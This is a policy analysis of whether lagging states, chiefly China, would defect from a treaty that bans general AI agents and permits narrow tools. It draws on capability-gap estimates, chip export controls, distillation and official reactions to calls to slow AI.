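# Incentives for lagging states to defect from treaties that allow only narrow AI tools

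## What would a tool-only AI treaty ban, and who would be behind?

A tool-only treaty bans general AI agents and permits narrow tools. A general agent is a highly capable AI system with broad competence that can act on its own. A narrow tool is built for one domain or task, such as playing chess or predicting the shapes of proteins, and may be far better than any human at that task. The idea appeals to people who fear losing control of AI but do not want to give up the new medicines it could help produce. As of December 2026, no such treaty is in force. Researchers have written similar proposals, but the two closest put the boundary between banned and permitted systems in a different place.

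One worry about such a treaty concerns the states that would sign it from behind. The argument has four steps:

1. The treaty bans general agents and lets every state go on improving its narrow tools.
2. One state, the leader, already has better tools than another, the laggard.
3. The leader stays ahead, because the treaty has taken away the technology with which the laggard might have jumped past it. This is lock-in.
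4. The laggard decides that a general agent, built in secret, is its only way to catch up. Breaking the ban, secretly or openly, is defection. Leaving by the treaty's own exit clause is merely withdrawal.

The argument needs all four steps. If the lagging state is not behind in tools, or would catch up anyway, it has no more reason to cheat than any other state. Steps three and four depend on how technology spreads and how states bargain. The first two are closer to questions of fact, but they are less certain than they seem.

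### Tools and agents

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) offers a useful way to tell tools from agents. Aguirre is a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. His essay sorts AI systems by three properties: autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of scope and the ability to adapt to new tasks), and intelligence (competence at cognitive work).

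Many AI systems have one or two of the three properties of autonomy, generality and intelligence. A chess program plays brilliantly but can do nothing else. A self-driving car is autonomous and competent, but only on roads. The chatbots of 2023 were general and fairly capable, but they mostly waited for someone to type. Aguirre sees the danger in systems that combine high levels of all three, and he wants nobody to build them. When he wrote in early 2025, only humans had that combination.

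All three come in degrees, as Aguirre points out, which makes them hard to define in a treaty. A language model that answers questions can also carry out tasks once a programmer has connected it to a browser and a bank account. Inspectors need something they can count, so both proposals below rely on compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI. Compute is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single addition or multiplication.

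### What the existing proposals would ban

Aguirre wants governments to require standard accounting of developers' compute, cap that compute, impose strict liability on anyone whose system combines the three properties, and regulate all other systems in tiers according to risk. His caps are 10^27 FLOP for training a system and 10^20 FLOP per second for operating one. He estimated that training the leading models of the time took 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, so the first cap allowed training runs ten to a hundred times larger. The second cap limits how fast a system can run. By his rough estimate, OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model announced in late 2024, would have needed about 10^20 FLOP per second to solve a well-known set of visual puzzles as quickly as a person does.

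Aguirre calls the systems that would remain legal Tool AI. The term covers narrow tools and also general-purpose systems that work at about the level of an average human, so long as people keep guaranteed control over them. Advanced coding assistants qualify. A lagging state could therefore lawfully keep training general models up to the cap. Aguirre would begin with domestic oversight and liability and leave international agreements for later.

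*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is much closer to a treaty. It comes from the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that expects superintelligence to end in human extinction if anyone builds it with present methods. The paper defines superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Its draft agreement leaves training runs below 10^22 FLOP unrestricted, requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and bans anything larger. Post-training, which is further training of an existing model, has a lower ceiling of 10^23 FLOP, according to MIRI's *Summary* of May 2026.

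The draft's limits are tight enough to ban training another model like DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese model that sent American technology stocks down in early 2025, which took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Aguirre's training cap is a thousand times higher than the draft's. Scher and colleagues set theirs lower because they do not know at what scale training becomes dangerous and prefer to err low. They also expect better algorithms to get more capability from the same amount of computation each year, so an international technical body could revise the thresholds.

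The draft restricts research as well as training. Article VIII covers research on more efficient AI chips, on spreading a training run across distant computers, and on methods that would make general-purpose systems much more capable or much cheaper to train. It expressly permits narrow applications, and MIRI gives medical diagnosis, scientific discovery and industrial automation as examples. The technical body could also authorise certain specialised training runs, such as medical ones. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a sister text on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, allows broader exceptions. Its governing council could, by a two-thirds vote, allow runs above 10^24 FLOP for self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other uses that the agency's director judges safe.

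Neither proposal is a pure tool-only treaty. Aguirre's permits general systems below a ceiling. The MIRI draft restricts systems mainly by size, with exemptions for some purposes, which gives odd results if it is read as a ban on agents. A very large protein model would need special permission, while a general model trained the year before could stay in use because the draft preserves access to current AI that counts as safe. A pure version would have to restrict systems by what they can do and how freely they act, and nobody has worked out how to inspect for that as easily as one can count chips.

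The distinction matters for the four steps because Aguirre's caps would still let a laggard legally develop better general models, which a pure tool-only treaty would not. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American technological lead among the drawbacks of their agreement, which is roughly the reverse of what step three predicts. They also admit that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

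### Who is ahead, and by how much

The United States leads in AI. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes the frontier as a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, three American companies. China is second, and its capability is spread across dozens of firms, including a food-delivery company.

A fair estimate of the gap between American and Chinese models in December 2026 is about six months, though anything from four to nine is defensible. *In A.I. Race, U.S. Models Have the Edge* (Volz and Metz, 2026) reported that Western experts generally put the gap at six months in September. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI capabilities, found a similar average over a longer period. From 2023 to the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen.

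The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within the US government, estimates how many months Chinese models lag behind American ones. It gives many models the same tasks, then applies item response theory, a technique from exam marking that estimates the difficulty of every question and the ability of every candidate together. The lag is the time between a Chinese model's release and the earlier release of an American model with the same estimated ability. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) matched that Chinese model, released in June, with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released the previous December, which gives a lag of six months. An earlier CAISI evaluation put another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4, about eight months behind.

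In July 2026 the gap briefly seemed to have closed. The Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which beat the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI in a test of front-end coding (programming the parts of software that users see). According to Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026), the model had "all but erased" the American lead. Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, wrote that the lead had seemingly shrunk from months to weeks.

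The British and American testing institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, tested Kimi K3's hacking ability in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). On average, Kimi K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps of a simulated attack on a company network, while the strongest American models completed 28.5. In a second test, models had to turn known flaws in a browser component into working attacks. The American models gained full control of the target in about 20 of 41 cases, and Kimi K3 did so in none. The institutes called these results preliminary, but differences this large are hard to attribute to noise.

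The most recent figure is worse for Beijing. In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* of a lag of up to nine months, citing export controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs). This figure belongs at the top of the range because it is a warning about what may happen.

Some reports give the gap as a percentage. Caixin Global (2026) cited a figure of 2.7% from Stanford University's AI Index, and China Daily, a state newspaper, put it at around 3% in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). These figures can be correct but misleading, because many public tests are now so easy for the best models that they all score near the top. On one set of competition mathematics problems, CAISI recorded 98.6% for GLM-5.2 and 100% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On a software test that CAISI wrote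 and never published, so that no developer could have trained on the answers, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. A 3% gap in test scores is therefore compatible with a lag of half a year.

Other countries are much further back. Scher and colleagues made a rough guess in November 2025 that if the United States and China both stopped, the next closest actor would need a couple of years to reach the point where they stopped. That estimate is for building a frontier model, which is much harder than using one. Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their models (the numbers that make a model work), and anyone with enough chips can download and run them. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best such open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by only four months on average. A state with almost no AI industry can therefore run a general model that is a few months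 old, even if it is years away from training its own.

### Why general models are a poor yardstick for tools

All of these figures compare general models, but step two of the argument is about narrow tools. The gap in narrow tools may be larger or smaller, and a state that is behind in general models could even be ahead in narrow tools.

The ranking of the leading American models already varies by subject. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gave OpenAI's model an overall score of 166 on Epoch AI's index against 164 for Anthropic's Fable 5.1, but in software engineering Anthropic's model led 167 to 164. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, found a similar pattern with a successor model, which came first across eleven fields, including chip design and biology, but did badly at software engineering. China's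 lag also varies by field. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 matched an American model from February 2026 in hacking, a lag of four months instead of six. A few weeks later, Kimi K3 topped the front-end coding chart but fell far short in the cyber tests.

The cyber results have a deeper problem, because the network attack tests a general model acting on its own over many steps, which is close to what a tool-only treaty would forbid. Without such systems, the two countries would be left with specialised software, such as programs that scan code for flaws, and the scores do not show how they compare in that.

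China may well be level with or ahead of the United States in some specialised fields. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, makes Seedance, a video generator that Gul ranks among the most capable of its kind. According to Caixin Global's summary of the Stanford index, the United States leads in the number of models and China leads in robots. Brookings, a Washington think tank, describes Chinese national programmes that push AI into manufacturing, drug discovery and scientific research, even though the country's top general models trail by "several months or more". A good narrow tool depends heavily on its field's data, laboratories and factories, which a lead in chatbots does not supply. Such a lead does help, because engineers use general models to write the code for other software, but how much it helps is an open question.

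In this argument, "leader" and "laggard" apply to one domain at a time. China could trail in cyber tools and lead in factory automation under the same treaty. Its defence ministry would probably care more about the cyber tools.

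## Would such a treaty preserve the leader's advantage in tools?

Such a treaty would preserve the leader's advantage in some tools for a long time. In others the advantage would fade, because past a certain point a better tool is barely more useful. Export controls would probably matter more than the treaty's text, since they can hold back a lagging state whether or not a treaty bans agents. The answer also depends on what counts as staying ahead.

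### Three ways to measure a lead

The simplest measure of the leader's advantage is the lag, the time the laggard needs to reach the leader's present level. Two other measures are the ratio of the two states' capabilities and the absolute difference between them. Suppose both states double their tools' capability every year and the laggard starts one year behind.

| Year | Leader | Laggard | Ratio | Difference | Difference with a ceiling of 32 |
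|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 16 | 8 | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| 4 | 32 | 16 | 2 | 16 | 16 |
| 5 | 64 | 32 | 2 | 32 | 0 |

Without a ceiling, the lagging state stays one year behind and the leader's tools stay twice as good, while the absolute difference doubles every year. The two states could therefore disagree about whether the gap is growing and both be right, if the lagging state measures the absolute difference and the leader measures the time lag or the ratio.

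If capability cannot rise above 32, because the treaty forbids it or the task allows no further improvement, the leader reaches that limit in year 4 and the laggard in year 5. The gap is then gone by every measure. It is widest just before it closes, so the laggard would need the most patience then.

A leader's advantage can grow as a ratio even while the lag in years stays about the same. Epoch AI compared the AI chips of Huawei, China's leading designer, with those of the American company Nvidia. Huawei's best chip of 2026 has about half the performance of an Nvidia chip that first shipped in 2022, which puts Huawei about four years behind. Epoch AI expects it to stay three to four years behind until at least 2030. Yet on paper, Nvidia's current chip does 6.75 times as much arithmetic per second as Huawei's, and that ratio should reach roughly 17.5 next year.

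A lag measured in months can also shrink while the gap in capability stays the same. After the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best score on Epoch AI's capability index rose by 14 points a year, so a gap of 8 points equaled about seven months. Epoch AI found that in 2026 the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by 8 points but by only four months. The most likely explanation is that progress at the frontier had sped up.

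### Which leads close by themselves

Many real tasks have a ceiling like the one in the table. Chess programs are still improving, but a cheap smartphone can already beat the world champion, so a state with the second-best chess program is at no meaningful disadvantage.

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, modelled how such a gap develops in language models. They compared a developer who always spends $1,000 on training with one whose spending grows about 3.6-fold every year. Both benefit from cheaper hardware (a factor of 1.4 a year) and better algorithms (a factor of 2.8 a year). A model's loss (its error in predicting text) falls with compute C roughly as 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7. The last term is error that no amount of compute removes, and each tenfold increase in compute removes only about 30% of the rest. With these figures, the gap in loss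 peaks a little over three years after the two developers start out equal, then shrinks towards zero, even though the gap in spending keeps growing.

Loss is a strange thing to care about, though. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same group, proves that the gap also closes on every measure with an upper limit, provided that more compute never lowers the score. On a measure without an upper limit, the gap closes, under mild conditions, only if the measure grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. Hardly anything grows that slowly. A billionfold increase in compute, from 10^18 to 10^27 FLOP, raises that double logarithm from 3.7 to 4.1.

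The same skill can have an upper limit on one measure and none on another. Suppose one program gets each step of a job right 99% of the time and a rival gets 99.5% right. On a test of single steps, they look almost identical. But if one failed step ruins the whole job, the first program has an even chance of finishing a job of about 69 steps, and the second a job of about 138. Each time the error rate halves, the length of job a program can handle doubles, and that length has no upper limit.

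A tool-only treaty would help a laggard because agents are meant for long chains of unsupervised steps, and banning them would remove much of the work where leads last longest. In July 2026, UK AISI found a gap consistent with this: GLM-5.2 trailed by four months on narrow cyber tasks but by seven on longer simulated attacks. This is weak evidence because it covers only one model in one field.

This is less reassuring where tools compete directly. If a contract or a battle goes to whichever side has the better software, a tiny edge may be enough to win, and Fogelson and colleagues concede that their mathematics does not cover such contests. They also note that the number of targets an attacker can hit and the speed of the attack may have no useful limit. Even where a gap does close, it may take many years, and the leader's advantage could well grow in the meantime.

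### What keeps a leader ahead

Compute is the United States' biggest advantage. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Adjusted for performance, Huawei's output is equivalent to 880,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips and Nvidia's to 23 million, which puts Huawei at less than 4% of Nvidia's total. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, assumes Huawei will make two million chips in 2026 and still puts the figure at 4%, falling to 2% in 2027.

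The immediate bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI chip. If Huawei used only Chinese-made memory of this type, its output could stay near 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times China's domestic supply of this memory in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

The United States also leads in money and staff. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) reports that the Stanford index put private AI investment in the United States at $285.9 billion. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu, two leading Chinese developers, combined. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around twice what DeepSeek pays, even after adjusting for Chinese prices. Most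 Chinese AI researchers who move to American institutions stay there.

These figures describe the race to build general models. A narrow tool usually needs far less compute and more of its users' knowledge. This gives China an advantage, because a company that runs AI in thousands of factories learns where it fails. China operates about two million industrial robots and installed roughly 295,000 in 2024, compared with 34,000 in the United States, according to Froman's *China, the United States, and the AI Race*. The small AI applications that run such machines do not need enormous data centres. If industrial tools improve mainly through data from use, China's lead in factories should be self-reinforcing.

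### Export controls

Since October 2022 the United States has barred sales of its most advanced AI chips to China. In November 2026 it also targeted rented computing power, with a rule described in ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). The rule requires overseas data centres that serve companies in China and several other countries to identify their end users. Exporters also need additional licences to sell chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where Washington sees a high risk of diversion.

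A ban on agents would not lift these controls. If a treaty permitted narrow tools but left the controls in place, China could build any tool it liked, but only with a small fraction of America's chips. For tools that keep improving with more compute, that would lock in America's lead. Beijing would have some reason to blame the treaty, since it would have given up agents and received no chips in return.

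How well the controls work is disputed. Chow recalls that in late 2022 some experts thought the United States was at least three years ahead, but more recent estimates put its lead in months. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that the controls have failed to hold Chinese firms back and have made an international agreement on AI safety harder to reach. The controls have certainly given customers to Huawei, which, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026), expects about $12 billion from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion the year before.

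But Huawei's sales are little evidence of whether it is catching up, and the chip ratio is getting worse for Beijing. Fogelson and colleagues offer a sensible way to reconcile the evidence. Chip controls delay a rival on tasks where performance has a ceiling, but can keep it behind on other tasks for as long as the controls last. They note that benchmarks scored from 0 to 100 are very common. A gap that closes on these benchmarks may persist on tasks without a ceiling.

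### What wears a lead away

Ideas spread quickly. A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins and perhaps the best-known narrow tool, within seven months of its release, using limited public information. *Keeping up with the GPTs*, which recounts this, argues that copying is unlikely to make up for a tenfold shortage of compute, partly because the leader copies too. China produces 41% of the most important AI papers by the Stanford index's count, so American companies can learn a lot from Chinese research.

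When a developer releases a model's weights, others get a whole system rather than just ideas, and nobody can recall the weights once they are public. A company that wants a tool for reading X-rays or checking welds can start from a free general model and train it further on its own data.

Another method is distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), a Reuters investigation of more than 300 Chinese documents, describes one such project. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 bilingual examples for training a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. An earlier review, AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), found military researchers also using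 distillation, with outputs from OpenAI and Anthropic.

### How much does distillation explain?

A laggard that relies on distilling the leader's models would struggle if the treaty withdrew them. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, calling it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. At a meeting in Chengdu in July 2026, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. An article from Fudan University in Shanghai treats the American campaign against it as a new round of technology controls.

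The American official's claim looks too strong. In *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be*, Beren (2026) writes from experience at Zyphra, an AI company that distils other firms' models. He says developers mostly use distilled data to give a model a start, and that the big gains come later from reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems with checkable answers and learns from its successes. Developers need their own compute and skill for that stage. Chan, who testified to the House select committee on China in April 2026, also thought distillation could improve models only to a limited extent, and pointed to original work that American researchers recognise.

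Epoch AI roughly estimates that distillation makes a developer's compute go several times further, which is not enough to cover a tenfold gap. The saving varies widely with the breadth of the skill. When DeepSeek distilled its R1 model into smaller ones, the smaller models needed several times less initial training compute to reach a given score on a set of hard science questions, and at least hundreds of times less on a set of mathematics problems. Very small models lose a lot of ability, however. R1 scored 79.8% on a mathematics competition, while the smallest distilled model scored 28.9%.

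So distillation helps most with narrow skills, the kind a tool-only treaty would still allow. But today's teacher models are general. If the treaty took the leader's strongest general models off the market, the laggard would lose its best source of training data, though it could still use models already published and answers already saved. It could also learn from the leader's narrow tools by querying them, but only if the leader sold access. A chemical company with an excellent catalyst-design program, for example, might prefer to sell the catalysts rather than access to the program.

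Even unlimited distillation would not put a laggard ahead. Epoch AI points out that copying a leader's ideas or outputs can only help a developer catch up, and that the developer needs its own innovations to overtake the leader.

### Which treaty terms freeze a gap

The harshest design for a laggard is a standstill, in which each state keeps the tools it has and stops improving them. In the table's example, a standstill in year 3 would permanently leave the leader at 16 and the laggard at 8. A common ceiling above both states would instead narrow the gap, because the leader would reach it first and the laggard could keep improving.

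A ceiling on compute falls somewhere between the two, and which it resembles more depends on the details. MIRI's draft agreement bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP. An H100 does very roughly 10^15 operations a second, so the chips Huawei makes in 2026 could in principle complete a run of that size in under a day, even at a fraction of their theoretical speed. Under a cap that low, America's advantage in chips would barely affect the largest model a state could train, although it would still let American firms run more experiments and serve more users.

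The same draft would also freeze part of the leader's advantage. It exempts existing models, including some trained with far more than 10^24 FLOP, but a state without such a model could not lawfully train one. Open-weight models considerably reduce this disadvantage, since the lagging state can download something nearly as good. A freeze would matter much more for unpublished specialised systems, such as a navy's submarine-tracking software. A treaty that capped those systems but exempted existing ones would favour whichever state had built the most before signing.

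The same choice arises with export rules. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future*, an analysis from July 2025, contrasts two American approaches to chips. Under its "freeze-in-place" policy, the Biden administration tried to widen the lead by restricting Chinese access ever more tightly. The "sliding scale" ties the rules to what China can make itself, so Nvidia may sell better chips as Huawei improves. A treaty could include either approach. A sliding scale would stop the chip ratio from growing without limit, but the laggard would still be buying chips worse than the leader's. Rhodium Group notes that Beijing would have an extra reason to support Huawei, because each advance at home would force Washington to relax its rules further.

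A lagging state that wants to catch up should therefore ask for a common ceiling, no exemption for old systems, and some relief from chip restrictions. The leader has obvious reasons to refuse all three, particularly the relief on chips.

### Would the laggard have overtaken anyway?

Lock-in is a grievance only if the laggard had a real chance of building a general agent first.

The record gives little sign that a lagging state would do better in a race to build agents. American companies have built every model at the frontier of Epoch AI's index since 2023, and China is weakest at the long autonomous tasks that agents would perform. Kimi K3, the Chinese model that caused alarm in July 2026, finished the simulated network attack set by UK AISI and CAISI in one attempt out of ten, while the two best American models managed six and seven. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026)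 says that before Kimi K3, American policymakers had taken comfort in estimates that the United States was six to 12 months ahead. They could still take some comfort in the American lead on long autonomous tasks. Agents would probably widen the gap further once they did much of the research on new AI, because the state with more chips could run more of them.

China may also still depend on American chips. DeepSeek adapted its V4 model to run on Huawei chips, but American officials say the company trained it on smuggled Nvidia chips, according to CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*.

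A lagging state could still overtake the leader. A new algorithm could change the order, as reasoning models did in 2024, though OpenAI released the first of them. Chinese chips may improve faster in the 2030s. Epoch AI thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much within two or three years, but is much less sure about what happens after that. The ban would probably remove both China's small chance of taking the lead and its larger chance of falling further behind. States with no frontier developer would lose almost nothing, since they were not going to take the lead.

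Tools may offer China a better chance of overtaking the leader. Froman suggests that AI deployed across factories and machines could eventually be more transformative than the most advanced chatbot. A treaty that banned agents would still allow countries to compete in this kind of AI, and China would start from a strong position because it installed more industrial robots in 2024 than the rest of the world combined.

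## How have lagging states responded to proposals to slow AI?

Nobody has yet offered any government a treaty that allows only narrow AI tools, so the nearest evidence is how governments reacted to proposals for a general slowdown. China has objected to American calls to slow AI, but most of its official anger has been about chip controls and sanctions.

### Amodei's proposal

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay urging AI companies to slow down so that safety work could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk quickly backed him. *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) describes how companies might check on each other. Amodei suggested putting independent evaluators inside each company, with access to its models, logs and internal messages.

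According to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026), Amodei also asked the US government to keep China from buying powerful AI chips or the machines that make them, to act against chip smugglers, and to stop China from using overseas data centres remotely. He wrote that such measures could "widen America's lead significantly" over the next three to five years, when he thought AI would matter most to the balance of power. In the same essay, he accepted that slowing AI worldwide would require China's cooperation.

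Combining a slowdown with a longer American lead has a logic. Amodei told CBS News that his "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China refused to slow down, and a longer lead would give American companies more time to be careful. But a Chinese official reading his essay would see the same person proposing to slow everyone down and to keep China behind.

### What Chinese officials said

On 14 September, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper the sound governance of AI, and called for open and inclusive development. Qi (2026) quotes him in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, an article in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. Rao (2026), in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*, reasonably interpreted the government's position as a refusal.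 But in the remark Qi quotes, Guo did not discuss evaluators or any other part of the plan, or the terms on which China might join one.

On 9 September, China's commerce ministry accused the United States of pursuing "technological hegemony". Stan reported that the ministry had called Amodei's essay further proof of this, but the essay came out three days after the accusation. The ministry was responding to an American advisory on distillation, as Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) and Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026) both report.

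The remark is therefore evidence of the ministry's view of limits on access to American technology, but not of its view of a slowdown. Yin (2026), a Chinese-language report on the ministry's statement, gives the fullest account. The spokesperson accused Washington of wanting a world in which only America wins, and of turning AI resources that should be open to all into the property of a few companies. The ministry threatened countermeasures but also offered talks on equal terms.

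China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) used similar language in July, when American officials were threatening sanctions over distillation. In a written answer to reporters, it called the threats "AI hegemonism" and said that some Chinese models were already in the lead. That claim complicates the argument that a treaty would drive a lagging state to cheat, which assumes that the state believes it is behind. Chinese officials may well believe privately that China is behind, but they had an obvious reason to deny it in July, since a company that is ahead has less need to steal.

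Chinese officials worry about AI. In September, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an essay listing six main risks, including a threat to the security of the political regime. Columnist Catherine Thorbecke argued in The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) that Beijing is less afraid of rogue AI than of people using AI to tear society apart. If she is right, a ban on general agents would benefit China less than a government that fears losing control of them, and China would want more in return for accepting it.

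### The researchers in Global Times

Global Times, a state newspaper, also collected reactions from Chinese researchers. They gave their own opinions, but the newspaper's editors chose which researchers to include, so the researchers' agreement is weak evidence of what Chinese experts in general think.

The most important argument came from Xiang Ligang, a commentator on telecoms and technology policy. In Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), he pointed out that Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wanted China to cooperate on pacing AI while asking for restrictions on chips, computing power and models that would slow China down. This is an objection to the terms of the deal, and it would be much weaker if the same slowdown were proposed without the restrictions.

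The others mostly questioned Amodei's motives. Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, noted that Chinese open-source models compete with Anthropic's on cost and performance, which gives the company a commercial reason to want Chinese developers cut off from American technology. Liu Shaoshan, an AI researcher in Shenzhen who once worked with Amodei, argued that companies profit from making AI sound dangerous. If people believe that AI will decide the future of civilisation, they treat an AI company as "strategic infrastructure", and its valuation goes up, he said. Some Americans share the suspicion, including the investor Chamath Palihapitiya, who accused Amodei of trying to concentrate power in Anthropic.

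Amodei could have all these motives and still be right about the risk. But motives matter to a state deciding whether to trust the other side to keep a bargain. Ma Jihua, a telecoms expert quoted by Qi, predicted that no company would slow down, because each wanted the others to slow while it kept going.

The companies' own accounts contradict Ma. *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) describes two essays of 30 November in which Amodei and Altman said they had slowed their own work. Anthropic delayed pre-training (the first and largest stage of training) of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Altman said OpenAI had slowed down "at a real competitive cost".

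Anthropic's six-week delay might not reassure anyone in Beijing, since it is short compared with an American lead of about six months. Anthropic also used the delay partly to tighten security around its model weights, which is sensible for safety but also makes the weights harder for a rival to steal.

### The talks between Trump and Xi

While officials and newspapers traded accusations, Xi Jinping spent three days in Washington in late September negotiating with Donald Trump. The two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). They did not agree to slow AI development. The White House said the two presidents had also agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

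Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. In the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls on the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that the leaders had agreed to establish minimum guardrails for AI safety. Xinhua's account does not mention guardrails, and BigGo Finance is a news aggregator, so it is safer to treat the guardrails as an intention than as a substantive commitment.

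On that day the United States, the leading state, seemed less interested in international rules than China, the lagging one. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that Trump opposed global rules that he said could constrain AI. Xi was urging coordination between two governments, which is much weaker than global regulation, so their positions differed less than they appear to. Still, the report does not fit the picture of an American president pressing a reluctant China to accept limits.

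Washington tightened its restrictions on exports of advanced AI chips just before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the chip dispute was unresolved. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought the new restrictions would test the improvement in relations.

### The Hong Kong forum

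The most detailed Chinese arguments against a slowdown came from advisers at a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December. *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* (Kanchwala, 2026) summarises the South China Morning Post's report of the forum. Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national advisory committee on AI strategy, said that "development is paramount" and that regulators should not hold AI back over one concern or another.

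Gao made an exception at the forum. He would restrict systems that can go beyond their original design limits or rewrite their own goals. This is closer to a tool-only treaty than to a slowdown, because it restricts only one kind of system. But it is much narrower than a ban on general agents, because it would allow an agent that could run a company's accounts, write its software and negotiate with its suppliers, as long as the agent did what its designers intended.

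Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who chaired the session, warned that developers may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits they set for it. If so, inspectors applying Gao's exception might learn that a system was illegal only after it had misbehaved.

Gong Ke, who runs a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, objected to powerful people with vested interests setting the pace of AI development. He preferred to let evidence and market forces set it, with compulsory incident reporting and strict safety rules like those for civil aviation. He also wanted Beijing and Washington to start using their new incident mechanism by agreeing on what counts as an AI accident. That would be useful because the mechanism's status was unclear more than two months after the September summit.

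Kanchwala's headline overstates the speakers' position by calling them "Chinese leaders". They advise the government or run institutes, and none was announcing policy. Xinhua's Chinese-language report on the forum from Hong Kong (Xie, 2026) quotes university heads and the city's justice secretary on the need for good governance, but leaves out Gao and the argument about slowing down.

### Russia, India and France

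States further behind have been more concerned with getting access to AI than with how fast it is developed. They made their best-known statements before Amodei's essay came out, and in response to different questions.

Russia has come closest to voicing the fear of lock-in. In 2017 Vladimir Putin told students that whoever led in AI would rule the world, and that nobody should have a monopoly on it. In 2023 he told a conference in Moscow that foreign dominance of AI in Russia would be unacceptable. Russia has also resisted limits on autonomy in weapons. In December 2023 it was one of four states to vote against a UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, which passed with 152 votes in favor. The resolution imposed no restrictions and mainly asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views.

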